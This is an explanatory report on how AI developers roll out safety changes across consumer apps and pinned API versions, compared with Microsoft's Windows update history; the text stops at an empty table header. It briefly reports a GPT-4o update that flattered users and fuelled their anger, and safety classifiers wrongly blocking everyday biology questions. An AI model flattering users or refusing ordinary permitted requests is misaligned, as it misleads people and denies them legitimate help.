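# Should AI developers push safety changes to consumers at once and let enterprises pin older versions?

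## What would it mean to split AI updates between consumers and enterprises?

AI developers keep changing their models after release. Some of these changes are safety changes, which are meant to reduce harm from the product, and the developer has to decide who receives each one and when. It could use separate update channels, which deliver changes to different groups of customers on different schedules. Microsoft announced such a split for Windows in 2015. Home PCs would get security fixes as soon as they were ready, while businesses would stay on a monthly cycle. Under the same split for AI, people who chat with an assistant would get a safety change at once, while companies that have built software on the same model could take it later or stay on an older version.

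OpenAI had a change of this kind ready in the autumn of 2025. ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, handled some users in crisis badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of the model on hard test conversations in which users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version stayed within OpenAI's rules in 27% of them, and a retrained version did so in 93%. Users in crisis are a small share of the total but a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

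ChatGPT users began to receive the retrained model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Businesses mostly reach the models through an API, which lets their own software call a developer's model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API has no matching entry that month. When a fix reaches the app first, a business whose software always calls the newest chat model gets it when the developer points the API's name for that model to the fixed version, perhaps weeks later. A business that has pinned an older version keeps the old behaviour until it switches or the developer withdraws that version. A business that has downloaded a model to its own machines gets the fix only if its staff install it.

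### Where a developer can make a fix

A developer can make a safety change in four places: the weights, the system prompt, an outer safeguard, and the account rules or product features around the model. They differ in how quickly the developer can change them and in whether a business can keep them unchanged by pinning, which means staying on a chosen version when newer ones appear.

The slowest way to update a model is to change its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting candidate goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and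 a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. Pinning a version does keep its weights fixed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to alter the weights of an existing version and to ship any update under a new name.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a developer can rewrite it in hours. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The rollout ended on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. The return to the previous weights started on Monday and took around 24 hours, even though those weights already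 existed and needed no training.

A prompt fix of this sort normally applies only to the developer's own apps. Businesses on the API write their own system prompts, and Anthropic notes in *System prompts* that changes to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API. API customers therefore do not get the fix, whether or not they pin an older version.

An outer safeguard is a filter, classifier or routing rule that runs outside the model, so a developer can change it without retraining the model. A classifier is a program that sorts messages into categories, here roughly "risky" and "not risky". OpenAI used an outer safeguard for the crisis problem before the retrained weights were ready. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a router that could switch a sensitive conversation to a more careful model, one message at a time (statement reproduced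 in Willison, 2025). Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model and sends many of the requests they catch to a less capable model.

These safeguards can change quickly and often. Anthropic decided to alter one group of them within days of launching Fable 5 in June 2026, and it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the classifiers to new threats. In August it loosened another group. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the August update cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85%.

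Pins usually do not stop any of this. Anthropic's promise covers only the model. The company warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) can change, occasionally with what it calls minor differences in behaviour. But a classifier that starts to block a topic makes a large difference to a customer who works on that topic. For this reason, the newsletter The Batch, in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, called any test score taken with the classifiers on "a moving target".

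Account rules set who may use a model and for what, while product features are the parts of an app that surround the conversation. For users in distress, for example, OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A developer can add features like these in an ordinary software release, and it can change a rule as fast as it can write and enforce it. Account rules apply whichever model version the customer has pinned. But break reminders exist only in the developer's own app, so a business that wants them in its product has to build them.

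### Snapshots, aliases and frozen versions

Pinning mostly concerns the weights, so the terms used to discuss it are mostly model names. A snapshot is a dated model version whose weights the developer promises not to change. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". Many snapshot names include the date, though some newer ones omit it.

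An alias is a model name that the developer can redirect to a newer snapshot. It can look almost the same as the name of a specific snapshot. In January 2026 OpenAI redirected the alias gpt-realtime-mini, the name of a small voice model, to a snapshot from December. OpenAI advised customers who wanted the earlier snapshot to call gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. The redirect gave new weights to businesses that used the alias, without any change to their code, but did not affect those already using the dated name.

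A frozen version is a pinned version that receives no changes until its retirement, the date the developer stops serving it. A pinned snapshot on a developer's servers has fixed weights, but it is rarely fully frozen because the classifiers and other systems around it change. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image input. The model names did not change, and OpenAI's *Changelog* recommended that customers who send images rerun their tests.

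The exposure window is the time between a fix being ready and a user receiving it. For someone using an app, it may be hours or days. On a monthly cycle, it is at most a month, and about two weeks on average if fixes become ready at random times. On a frozen version, it lasts until the customer upgrades or the developer retires the version, and for a copy on a customer's own machines, it may never end.

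### Who the customers are

People who use an assistant app have the least control over updates. The developer controls the weights, prompt, safeguards and features, and users mostly have to accept changes, although paying users can often pick an older model for a while. Consumers don't always all get the same update at once. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. Employees who use ChatGPT through their employer are harder to classify because they use the same app, but an administrator's settings can affect which models they see.

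A business that uses an API builds its own product on the model. It writes the system prompt, connects the model to its databases and tests the product against one version of the model. It also chooses between a snapshot and an alias. OpenAI has an alias, chat-latest, that follows the model in ChatGPT. It offers this alias for testing recent improvements, but recommends its main model family for products in regular use.

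The third kind of customer uses a model that differs from the developer's or runs outside the developer's control. A fine-tuned model is a model trained further on a customer's own examples, starting from one particular snapshot. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI extended one of its existing fine-tuning methods to three GPT-4.1 snapshots, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and two smaller models of the same date. If OpenAI later corrects the weights in a newer snapshot, the customer's model does not get the correction unless someone repeats the extra training on the new snapshot. A self-hosted model runs on the customer's own computers. It has to be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, such as the two that OpenAI released in August 2025 for teams that wanted to use their own infrastructure. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot replace the copies customers have already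 downloaded.

Splitting updates by type of contract would leave part of the public on older versions, because enterprise customers can build products for the public. Suppose a company builds a public symptom checker on a pinned snapshot. The developer counts the company as a business customer, but the people using the product may be as frightened or unwell as anyone on ChatGPT, and they probably don't know which model they are talking to. OpenAI has built tools for this arrangement. API customers can attach a code to each request that identifies the end user, and according to OpenAI, a dashboard has shown customers their blocked requests by code since June 2026.

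### Why a safety change is not quite a security patch

A security patch usually closes a defined hole. Some flaw in the code lets an attacker in, the patch removes the flaw, and the attack stops working. Patches can break other things by accident, but the intended change is narrow, and an engineer can check whether the hole is still there. A safety change shifts behaviour by degrees. These are some of the scores from before and after the October 2025 fix, as OpenAI published them:

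| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania: answers within the rules | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot: answers within the rules | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Instructions for self-harm: answers within the rules | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism: answers within the rules | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions: rate of invented answers (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

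The gains are large but incomplete. OpenAI built the first four tests from cases its models were getting wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, but about one in fourteen of the hard mental health cases still went badly after the fix. Scores in the last three rows got slightly worse. The drop on extremism may be chance. The factual test has about 4,000 questions, so its losses are harder to dismiss, and a business that uses the model to look things up would want to know about them before switching.

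There is also no agreed point at which the work is finished. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors to judge replies to people in serious distress, the experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

A safety change can also make the model refuse or divert harmless requests, and with rare dangers this is hard to avoid. At the 0.15% rate cited earlier, 15 of every 10,000 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A classifier that caught all 15 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 100 people who were in no danger, or nearly seven for each person who was. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases. Before August 2026, Anthropic's biology safeguards wrongly caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. For a company whose software explains lab results to patients, that is a regression, meaning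 that something that worked before an update fails after it.

The comparison with Windows is weakest on why businesses delay updates. A business that delays a Windows patch mainly fears side effects, but one that delays a safety change may object to the intended effect, because it tested and paid for the model's existing behaviour.

### The options

A developer with a safety change ready could follow any of four policies:

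- Everyone at once: every customer the developer can reach receives the change the day it is ready, pinned or not.
- Consumers first: app users receive it that day, and businesses follow once its effects on app users are clear.
- Monthly for enterprises: app users receive it that day, and businesses receive it on a fixed date each month, with an out-of-band update (one outside the schedule) if the danger is urgent.
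- Frozen on request: a business that asks for it keeps its version unchanged until it chooses to move or the version retires.

A developer can also choose a different policy for each of the four places. It might let a business keep the same model weights until the model is retired, but change the classifiers around them for everyone on the same day. Anthropic's terms for the Claude API are already close to this.

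## What did Microsoft decide, and did the split last?

The split Microsoft announced for Windows 10 in May 2015 did not last. Microsoft now releases its regular security fixes to home and business PCs on the same day, the second Tuesday of the month. Businesses can still delay installing them, and Microsoft has spent much of 2026 trying to shorten that delay.

### From any day to the second Tuesday

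Until October 2003, Microsoft published Windows patches whenever they were ready. This was hard on companies with thousands of PCs. A patch can stop other programs from working, so administrators try it on a few machines first and then find a time to restart the rest. Without a fixed release day, they could not plan this work, and a new patch could arrive while they were still testing the last one.

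Many companies fell behind on installing patches. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which copied itself from one database server to the next, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Blaster, a worm that spread among Windows PCs that August, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks before. In October Microsoft moved to monthly patch releases, and administrators came to call the release day Patch Tuesday.

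On a monthly schedule, a finished fix can sit for weeks before anyone gets it. In return, administrators know when to expect it and can test a whole month's fixes together.

An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, find the flaw that the patch removes, and attack machines that don't have the patch yet. Some administrators call the day after the release "Exploit Wednesday" for this reason. So if one group of customers gets a fix early, the others may be in more danger than if nobody had received it, unless attackers already knew about the flaw.

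### The plan of May 2015

Terry Myerson, who then ran Windows, presented the new plan at Ignite, a Microsoft conference for IT staff. Threatpost quoted him as saying that Microsoft would not deliver every update to every consumer "on one day of the month". The site declared Patch Tuesday's 12-year run essentially over. BetaNews' *Microsoft slams Android's update policy, announces 24x7 update plans for Windows 10* (2015) reported that home users would get security updates on any day of the month. Businesses would stay on the monthly cycle because Microsoft planned to test each update on home users first.

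The evidence for that last reason is thin. BetaNews gave it as the company's plan but did not quote Myerson on it. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows Update for Business* (2015), which Myerson published that day, mentions neither the two schedules nor any testing on home users. In it, he promises a "continuous update process" for all Windows 10 devices, including phones.

Home PCs would have made a large test group. At the time, Microsoft was updating more than 850 million devices through Windows Update, its free update service. A fault that affected one device in 10,000 would have shown up on 85,000 of them, far more than any laboratory could test. Their owners would have had to live with the fault until Microsoft fixed it.

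Myerson's post, which is mostly about businesses, introduced Windows Update for Business, a free service for the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows. An administrator could sort a company's PCs into groups, called rings, that received an update one after another. If the update broke something in the first ring, the administrator could hold it back from the rest. Under the written plan, a company would therefore test updates on some of its own PCs.

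The service let companies choose when to update but not which fixes to take. Until then, many administrators had installed some patches and skipped others. Myerson objected in his post that this delayed updates, made a lot of work for IT departments, and produced combinations of patches that Microsoft had never tested, since it tests Windows as a whole. A company that skipped three patches out of ten could end up with a version of Windows that almost no one else ran, and with faults that few others had.

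Microsoft offered a "Long Term Servicing Branch" for machines that must not change, such as those running critical equipment. PCs on this branch got security updates but no new functions. It is the closest thing in the 2015 plan to a frozen version of an AI model, but fixes work very differently in the two cases. Engineers can usually fix a security flaw in one part of Windows without changing the rest, so a customer could keep the same features for years and still receive fixes. A correction to a model's weights reaches customers only in a new snapshot, where other behaviour may have changed too.

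Microsoft assigned customers to the two update schedules by Windows edition. According to Threatpost, businesses that did not run Pro or Enterprise would lose the monthly update date, as consumers would. A dentist with two PCs running Windows Home would therefore have been among the first to get each update, and probably had nobody on staff to fix a bad one. A vendor can easily check which edition a customer runs, but the edition only roughly indicates whether that customer can cope with a bad update.

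Home users also had less say over updates. Chris Goettl, then a product manager at the patching company Shavlik, told Softpedia that Home PCs would apply updates as they arrived, much as phones do, while business customers would still get them on the second Tuesday of the month for "predictability and control". Softpedia concluded that home users would more or less become the testers, and noted that earlier Microsoft updates had caused problems on people's computers.

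*Windows 10 to run rings around customers* reports that Myerson told a conference of Microsoft's business partners in July 2015 that consumers could choose a ring too. Those in the fast ring would get updates first, and those in the slow ring would get slightly more reliable code later. Steve Kleynhans, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said a ring would set "your place in the queue", not the number of updates a PC received. Some consumers would have waited by choice, so the split between homes and businesses was already less sharp than it had sounded in May.

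Not everyone thought businesses needed the slower schedule. *Patch Tuesday may be dead, but Microsoft's not confessing to the crime* collected the views of three security specialists, who expected the monthly patch date to stop mattering for consumers but not for companies. But one of them, John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said companies already coped well with web browsers that updated at any time.

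### What Microsoft does now

Under its current rules, Microsoft releases regular security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, usually at 10 a.m. Pacific Time. The updates go out that day through both Windows Update and the tools companies use to manage their PCs. The rules set no earlier date for the Home edition. *Understanding Windows monthly updates* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Chris Morrissey, who described the same practice in a July 2026 guide: "Most individuals and organizations regularly deploy monthly security updates".

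When a problem can't wait for the next monthly release, Microsoft publishes an out-of-band update. Critical updates go out automatically through the same channels as the monthly release. Less critical ones are available only from an online catalogue, so users and administrators have to download them themselves.

Microsoft still treats consumers and businesses differently, but the difference is in how they get new features. It introduces new Windows 11 features gradually on PCs that no organisation manages, including most home PCs. It later adds them to a monthly update, but on managed PCs it turns off those most likely to disrupt work until the organisation installs the next annual version of Windows.

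| | PC that no organisation manages | PC that an organisation manages |
|---|---|---|
| Regular security fixes | Released on the second Tuesday | Released on the same day, but the administrator can delay them |
| New features | Arrive gradually, some before the monthly release | Disruptive ones stay off until the next annual version |

An AI developer that wanted to copy this practice would first have to decide whether a safety change is more like a security fix, which everyone should get on the same day, or a new feature, which consumers can get first and businesses can adopt after testing it. Safety changes often resemble both. The October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant, for example, protected people in crisis but slightly reduced the model's factual accuracy.

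Microsoft has found other people to try updates early. On the fourth Tuesday of each month, it publishes a preview of the next month's changes for administrators and enthusiasts who choose to install it. The preview contains features and ordinary repairs but no new security fixes, which Microsoft tests internally and through a separate validation programme before release. This avoids Softpedia's complaint about the 2015 plan, at least for security fixes, because the people who try a preview have asked for it.

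### Why Microsoft may have dropped the plan

Microsoft does not appear to have explained publicly when or why it decided to return home PCs to the second Tuesday. The way Windows updates work suggests two reasons, though neither is confirmed.

The stronger one is the danger to businesses. If home PCs had received a fix on the 15th and most businesses had waited until the second Tuesday of the next month, attackers could have studied the fix for weeks while the businesses were still vulnerable. Businesses might have been able to take the fix early, as some of the 2015 coverage assumed, but any that kept to the monthly date would have been worse off than before. This problem has grown since. Microsoft's security team wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, published in May 2026, that AI lets people study patches faster.

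The other reason is that Microsoft's updates are cumulative, so each one contains all the earlier fixes as well as the new ones. Microsoft does this so that PCs don't end up with different mixtures of patches. But even a small fix then goes out in a large package, which Microsoft has to test as a whole and which usually requires a restart. Publishing such a package several times a month would have meant more testing for Microsoft and more restarts for people at home.

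Only the second reason carries over easily to AI. New weights also come as a package, so a customer can't take one improvement without the others. The first reason is weaker for a model on a developer's own servers. Attackers can compare the old and new versions' answers, but they can't download and compare the weights as they could with an open-weight model.

### More fixes and shorter deadlines in 2026

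The monthly release has become much larger. Microsoft fixed 63 flaws in November 2025, according to Petri's *Microsoft November 2025 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2025). Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 in July 2026, excluding about 480 flaws in the Edge browser and the software it is built on. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) listed 973 for September, and Harper's *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* (2026) reported 1,413 for October.

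In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) counted 1,093 Microsoft security fixes in November 2026 and more than 5,100 since the start of the year. The average a year earlier was around 100 a month. These counts come from different organisations, which don't all include the same products, but that can't explain such a large rise.

*Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes how Microsoft uses several AI models to scan Windows code for flaws and debate whether each suspected flaw is real. A second system then tries to prove the remaining flaws, and engineers receive only those it confirms. AI also suggests repairs and picks the tests that a repair is most likely to fail, but people still review the code.

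Most of these flaws will never hurt anyone. Attackers were already using two of the 973 flaws in the September release, and one of the 1,093 in November. Goettl, who now works at the software company Ivanti, told Krebs that about 95,000 flaws across all software makers had received official numbers in 2026. Over the same period, the US government had added 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, or about one for every 440. Goettl advised dealing with the flaws on that list quickly and leaving the rest to the normal schedule. But nobody knows in advance which flaws will join the list, and AI can help attackers as well as defenders.

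Microsoft has responded by asking businesses to install updates sooner. John Cable of the Windows team wrote in *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (17 November 2026) that a device should have the latest security update within three days of release to count as "Current". This depends on three settings. The deferral is how long a PC waits before it is offered the update, the deadline is how long the user then has to install it, and the grace period is extra time before a forced restart. A company with a seven-day deferral, a one-day deadline and a two-day grace period could take ten days to install an update, more than three times the recommended limit.

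The default deadline is now one day. Microsoft's management service also warns administrators when their settings are likely to leave devices out of date. Administrators can still defer or pause an update, so the three days are only advice. Microsoft is also trying to remove one common reason for delay through hotpatching, which applies some security updates without restarting the PC.

Many businesses take much longer than three days to install updates. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reported that fewer than half of the enterprise devices in one sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. The sample may not be typical of all companies. But if a typical business PC takes more than two weeks to install a fix that has already waited about two weeks for release, it is exposed for roughly a month or longer.

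The 2015 plan would have removed the first two weeks of the wait, and only for home users. Cutting a business PC's wait from more than 14 days to three removes at least 11 days, nearly as much. Those days are also more dangerous, because attackers can study a patch only after its release. Microsoft can do this without putting homes and businesses on different schedules.

Similarly, AI developers could give consumers a safety change before businesses, or release it to both at once and try to get businesses to adopt it sooner. A developer that serves its own model can see which customers still call an old snapshot, so it could send them the kind of warning that Microsoft gives administrators.

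### When an update breaks something

Administrators have good reasons to delay updates. In January 2022, Microsoft's security updates made some of the servers that check employees' logins restart repeatedly. On some other servers, the updates prevented virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, from starting. Microsoft published emergency fixes six days later. A company that installed the updates on the first day might have had employees who couldn't log in, and waiting a week would have avoided both problems.

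Testing on home users would not have caught these faults, because home PCs don't do that kind of work. This is a serious limit on the reasoning BetaNews reported in 2015. A large group of testers is good at finding rare faults, but only in the tasks they do. Chat users could miss faults in an AI model in the same way. Many would notice if it started to flatter them, but few would notice if it got worse at copying invoice figures into the exact format an accounting program expects.

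Microsoft has also made bad updates easier to undo. Its Known Issue Rollback tool can reverse a single faulty change and leave the rest of the update in place, as Microsoft explained in July 2026, so customers keep that month's security fixes. There is no equally simple tool for a model's weights. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it restored the previous version and lost any improvements the update had made.

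Some machines have to be available at certain times, and Cable gives the examples of a kiosk, a medical device and a manufacturing system. Administrators can now set maintenance windows so that these machines update only during chosen hours. This lets a business choose the hour of an update without leaving the machine on old software for months.

### Software on the customer's machines and services in the cloud

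Patch Tuesday has never covered everything Microsoft sells. In the May 2026 note, Microsoft's security team called it a "predictable rhythm for on-premises software", meaning software that runs on the customer's own machines. Microsoft updates its cloud services, which run in its own data centres, whenever it needs to, and customers often don't have to do anything. Some of the 621 flaws that Zero Day Initiative counted in July 2026 were in these cloud services, and users had nothing to install.

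Microsoft releases Windows patches on a set day each month mainly because customers have to install the patches themselves. They need time to test the patches, staff to install them and a moment to restart. With a cloud service, Microsoft makes the change on its own servers, so no customer falls behind and attackers can't download the old and new versions to compare them. If the change causes problems, Microsoft can reverse it for everyone.

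An AI model that runs on the developer's servers has most of these advantages. The developer can change a classifier or a system prompt without asking anyone to install it, try the change on a small share of requests first, and go back to the old version. There is little reason to hold such changes for a monthly date, because the work the date was meant to organise is gone.

New weights fit the comparison less well. When Microsoft closes a security hole in its email service, people's email keeps working as before, but when a developer replaces a model's weights, any answer may change, including answers that a customer's software depends on. The customer may therefore have a lot to test, even with nothing to install. Snapshots give API customers some of the control that a Windows administrator has, and in one way more. A business can pin a snapshot and stay on it until the developer retires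 it, whereas an administrator who puts off a security update for a month will see warnings from Microsoft that the devices are exposed.

A company that downloads an open-weight model is again in the position of an on-premises customer. It usually has no equivalent of Windows Update to deliver new versions and no default one-day deadline.

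## How do AI developers release changes now?

AI developers already update consumers and businesses at different speeds, and the gap is much wider than the one Microsoft planned in 2015. Chat app users get a new default model when the developer switches it on, while a business that pins a snapshot on the API can often keep it for a year or more. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will serve two 2024 snapshots of it to API customers until 14 January 2027.

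AI developers' published rules for API versions cover names, notice periods and end dates, but contain very little about safety changes. Under most of these rules, a model retrained to respond better to users in crisis is an ordinary new version, and customers can switch to it when they like.

### Chat apps and administrators' controls

Users of a chat app mostly have to accept the developer's changes, and the default model changes often. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI updated chat-latest, the API alias that follows ChatGPT, and said it would keep updating the snapshot behind it regularly.

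The alias points to the latest ChatGPT model for "Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users". Plus and Pro are plans for individuals, while Business and Enterprise are for organisations, so a bank employee using ChatGPT at work may get the same new model as someone who pays for it at home. How soon people get a change depends more on whether they use the app or the API than on whether their employer pays.

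Administrators of business plans can delay some changes for a short time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it gave workspaces on its Enterprise plan and its Edu plan for universities an early-access switch that was off by default. After seven days, GPT-5.1 became the default model there too. The default setting therefore gave organisations a week's delay, long enough to warn staff and try some common tasks. But the switch only controlled access to the new model, so administrators could not use it to delay a change to ChatGPT's safeguards.

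Companies can have much more control when they build their own AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as filling in a form. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, developers can choose which actions, such as payments or changes to data, need a person's approval when a Gemini model operates a computer. An administrator can require some of these protections across the organisation.

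Google Cloud's customers can also switch one protection off, so they decide whether to have it as well as when. The platform can check an agent's actions against rules the customer has written, and by default it also checks whether they match what the user intended. Since 26 October 2026, customers have been able to turn off this second check. Google Cloud warns that doing so weakens the defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page or document.

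### Fixed versions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as models tuned for chat or coding, get at least three months. Preview models may get only two weeks, and OpenAI advises businesses not to build important products on them unless they can switch models quickly. It emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and their software can look up the shutdown date through the API.

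OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 six months later, on 11 December. The snapshot will then be 16 months old. If OpenAI had corrected a fault by releasing newer weights a month after the snapshot came out, a customer who kept using the snapshot until the shutdown would have gone without the correction for 15 months.

Some snapshots last longer. GPT-4.1 will be 21 months old when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027, and the older of the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots will be 29 months old. OpenAI gave customers of both models three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. It says it may move faster when safety or compliance requires it, but it lists these two shutdowns without giving a reason.

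OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated computing capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date in the standard API. It asks anyone interested to contact its sales team, so this is probably an option for large customers.

A customer who waits until the last day also has a bigger change to test. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, so the customer would move from a 2024 model to a 2026 one in a single step. Any safety changes would arrive together with two years of other changes.

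Anthropic gives less notice. Its *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and the five retirement announcements the company made between February and November 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. It has sometimes given more, as with Claude Opus 3, whose customers had just over six months, from June 2025 to January 2026.

Anthropic also names an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will be available until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic often retires models soon after the first year. It retired the August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 after exactly 12 months and the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

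Developers usually retire models for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that this has drawbacks, including the loss of models that researchers want to keep studying. The last customers pinned to an old model can therefore end up getting a safety fix only when that model is retired, on a date that depends mainly on computing capacity.

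When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Customers aren't moved to a new model without choosing it, which protects them from a replacement they haven't tested. But if a company misses the emails announcing the retirement, perhaps because the employee who used to read them has left, its product stops working that day.

### Google's fast and slow channels

Google often handles a model's last day differently. On its Gemini API, which is open to any developer, it has started to redirect requests from old models to newer ones. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was only eight weeks old, and according to its release notes it began answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. It also deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was less than five months old, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash that day.

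Since 1 December 2026, Google has also redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Google announced the change on 2 November, 45 days after telling customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice".

Gemini 4 Argon will be available for even less time than most models. Google released it on 13 October 2026 and will redirect customers to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks later. According to Releasebot, Google warned that Carbon may do more "thinking", the working a model writes before its answer, which customers pay for. A customer's bills could rise and its product could slow down without any change to its own code. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder because the replacement no longer accepts some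 settings that customers had been sending.

The name gemini-3.7-flash looks like a fixed version, and Google presumably treated it as one for eight weeks before making it an alias. Google also has names that are openly aliases, and customers who choose one have at least agreed to be moved to a different model. For example, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

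Google did not present the redirections as safety measures, but they show how a policy of updating everyone at once would work for model weights. If Gemini 3.8 Flash were better than 3.7 with users in crisis, every product that had been running on 3.7 would have improved on the same day, including products whose makers did not know about the problem. Those makers would also have had no chance to find out what else had changed.

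Google runs a slower channel for larger businesses. Google Cloud sells Gemini models through a separate enterprise platform, and under its May 2026 rules each stable model had its own retirement date, typically a year or more after release. New access closed a month before that date, and requests to a retired model usually returned an error. Customers who wanted the latest stable version in a model family could use an alias that updated automatically.

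On 16 November 2026, more than five weeks after the redirections began on the Gemini API, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as available to enterprise customers. It had also postponed the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, by more than five months, to March 2027.

Another extension appears in a customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. The customer, which runs a family wellness app, wrote that Google had told it Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. The customer wanted to upgrade but had to keep its data processing in Canada, and the recommended replacements seemed to run only elsewhere. Some businesses stay on an old version because they have no suitable replacement. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in that Canadian region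 on 9 November.

Of the companies discussed here, Google comes closest to Microsoft's 2015 plan because it offers some of the same models through a fast channel and a slow one. But both channels are for software developers. A two-person company that signs up for the Gemini API is in much the same position as the dentist with Windows Home.

### Upgrade settings on Azure and Amazon Bedrock

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company that resells them. Microsoft's Azure service sells OpenAI's models, among others, and lets customers decide in advance how to handle new versions. On its standard deployments, Microsoft offers three settings:

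- Upgrade when a new default version becomes available.
- Upgrade when the current version expires.
- Never upgrade automatically. If the customer does nothing, the deployment stops working when the model retires.

A company can choose a different setting for each deployment, meaning each copy of a model it has set up for use. It could let an internal test system follow the new default and keep its public product on the old version until it expires. This resembles the rings that Microsoft introduced for Windows in 2015, with the company's test system getting the change first.

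Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default. It keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date, so a company that has problems with the new version can switch back. For generally available OpenAI models, Microsoft sets the earliest retirement date at 365 days after launch and gives at least 60 days' notice. It can retire preview models after 90 to 120 days.

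Upgrading at expiry avoids the worst outcome of each of the other settings. The business keeps its tested version for as long as Microsoft offers it, and its product doesn't stop working if everyone forgets the expiry date. But a safety change to the weights could take a year to reach the business, and it would come in a version that the business may not have tested.

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, doesn't automatically move customers to newer models. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on the service and six months' notice before AWS retires them. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers newer models, sets the notice at six months for most models and 45 days for the rest.

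AWS sets its own retirement dates, so it can keep offering a model after the model's developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms on 30 November 2026, but AWS plans to keep it until 8 April 2027. AWS scheduled Claude 3 Sonnet's removal from one Canadian region for 27 November 2026, 16 months after Anthropic retired it in July 2025.

AWS moves customers off many of these older models gradually. Once the notice period begins, new customers can't start using a model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. After at least three months of the notice period, the model enters "public extended access", when its developer can raise the price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches this stage on 8 January 2027. These rules reduce the number of customers on an old version before the final date, while businesses that need it can pay to keep using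 it until then.

The table compares the main rules. The lifespans for OpenAI and the Gemini API come from retirements that took effect or were scheduled in 2026.

| Service | Way to follow new versions automatically | Notice before retirement | Life of a generally available version | On the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
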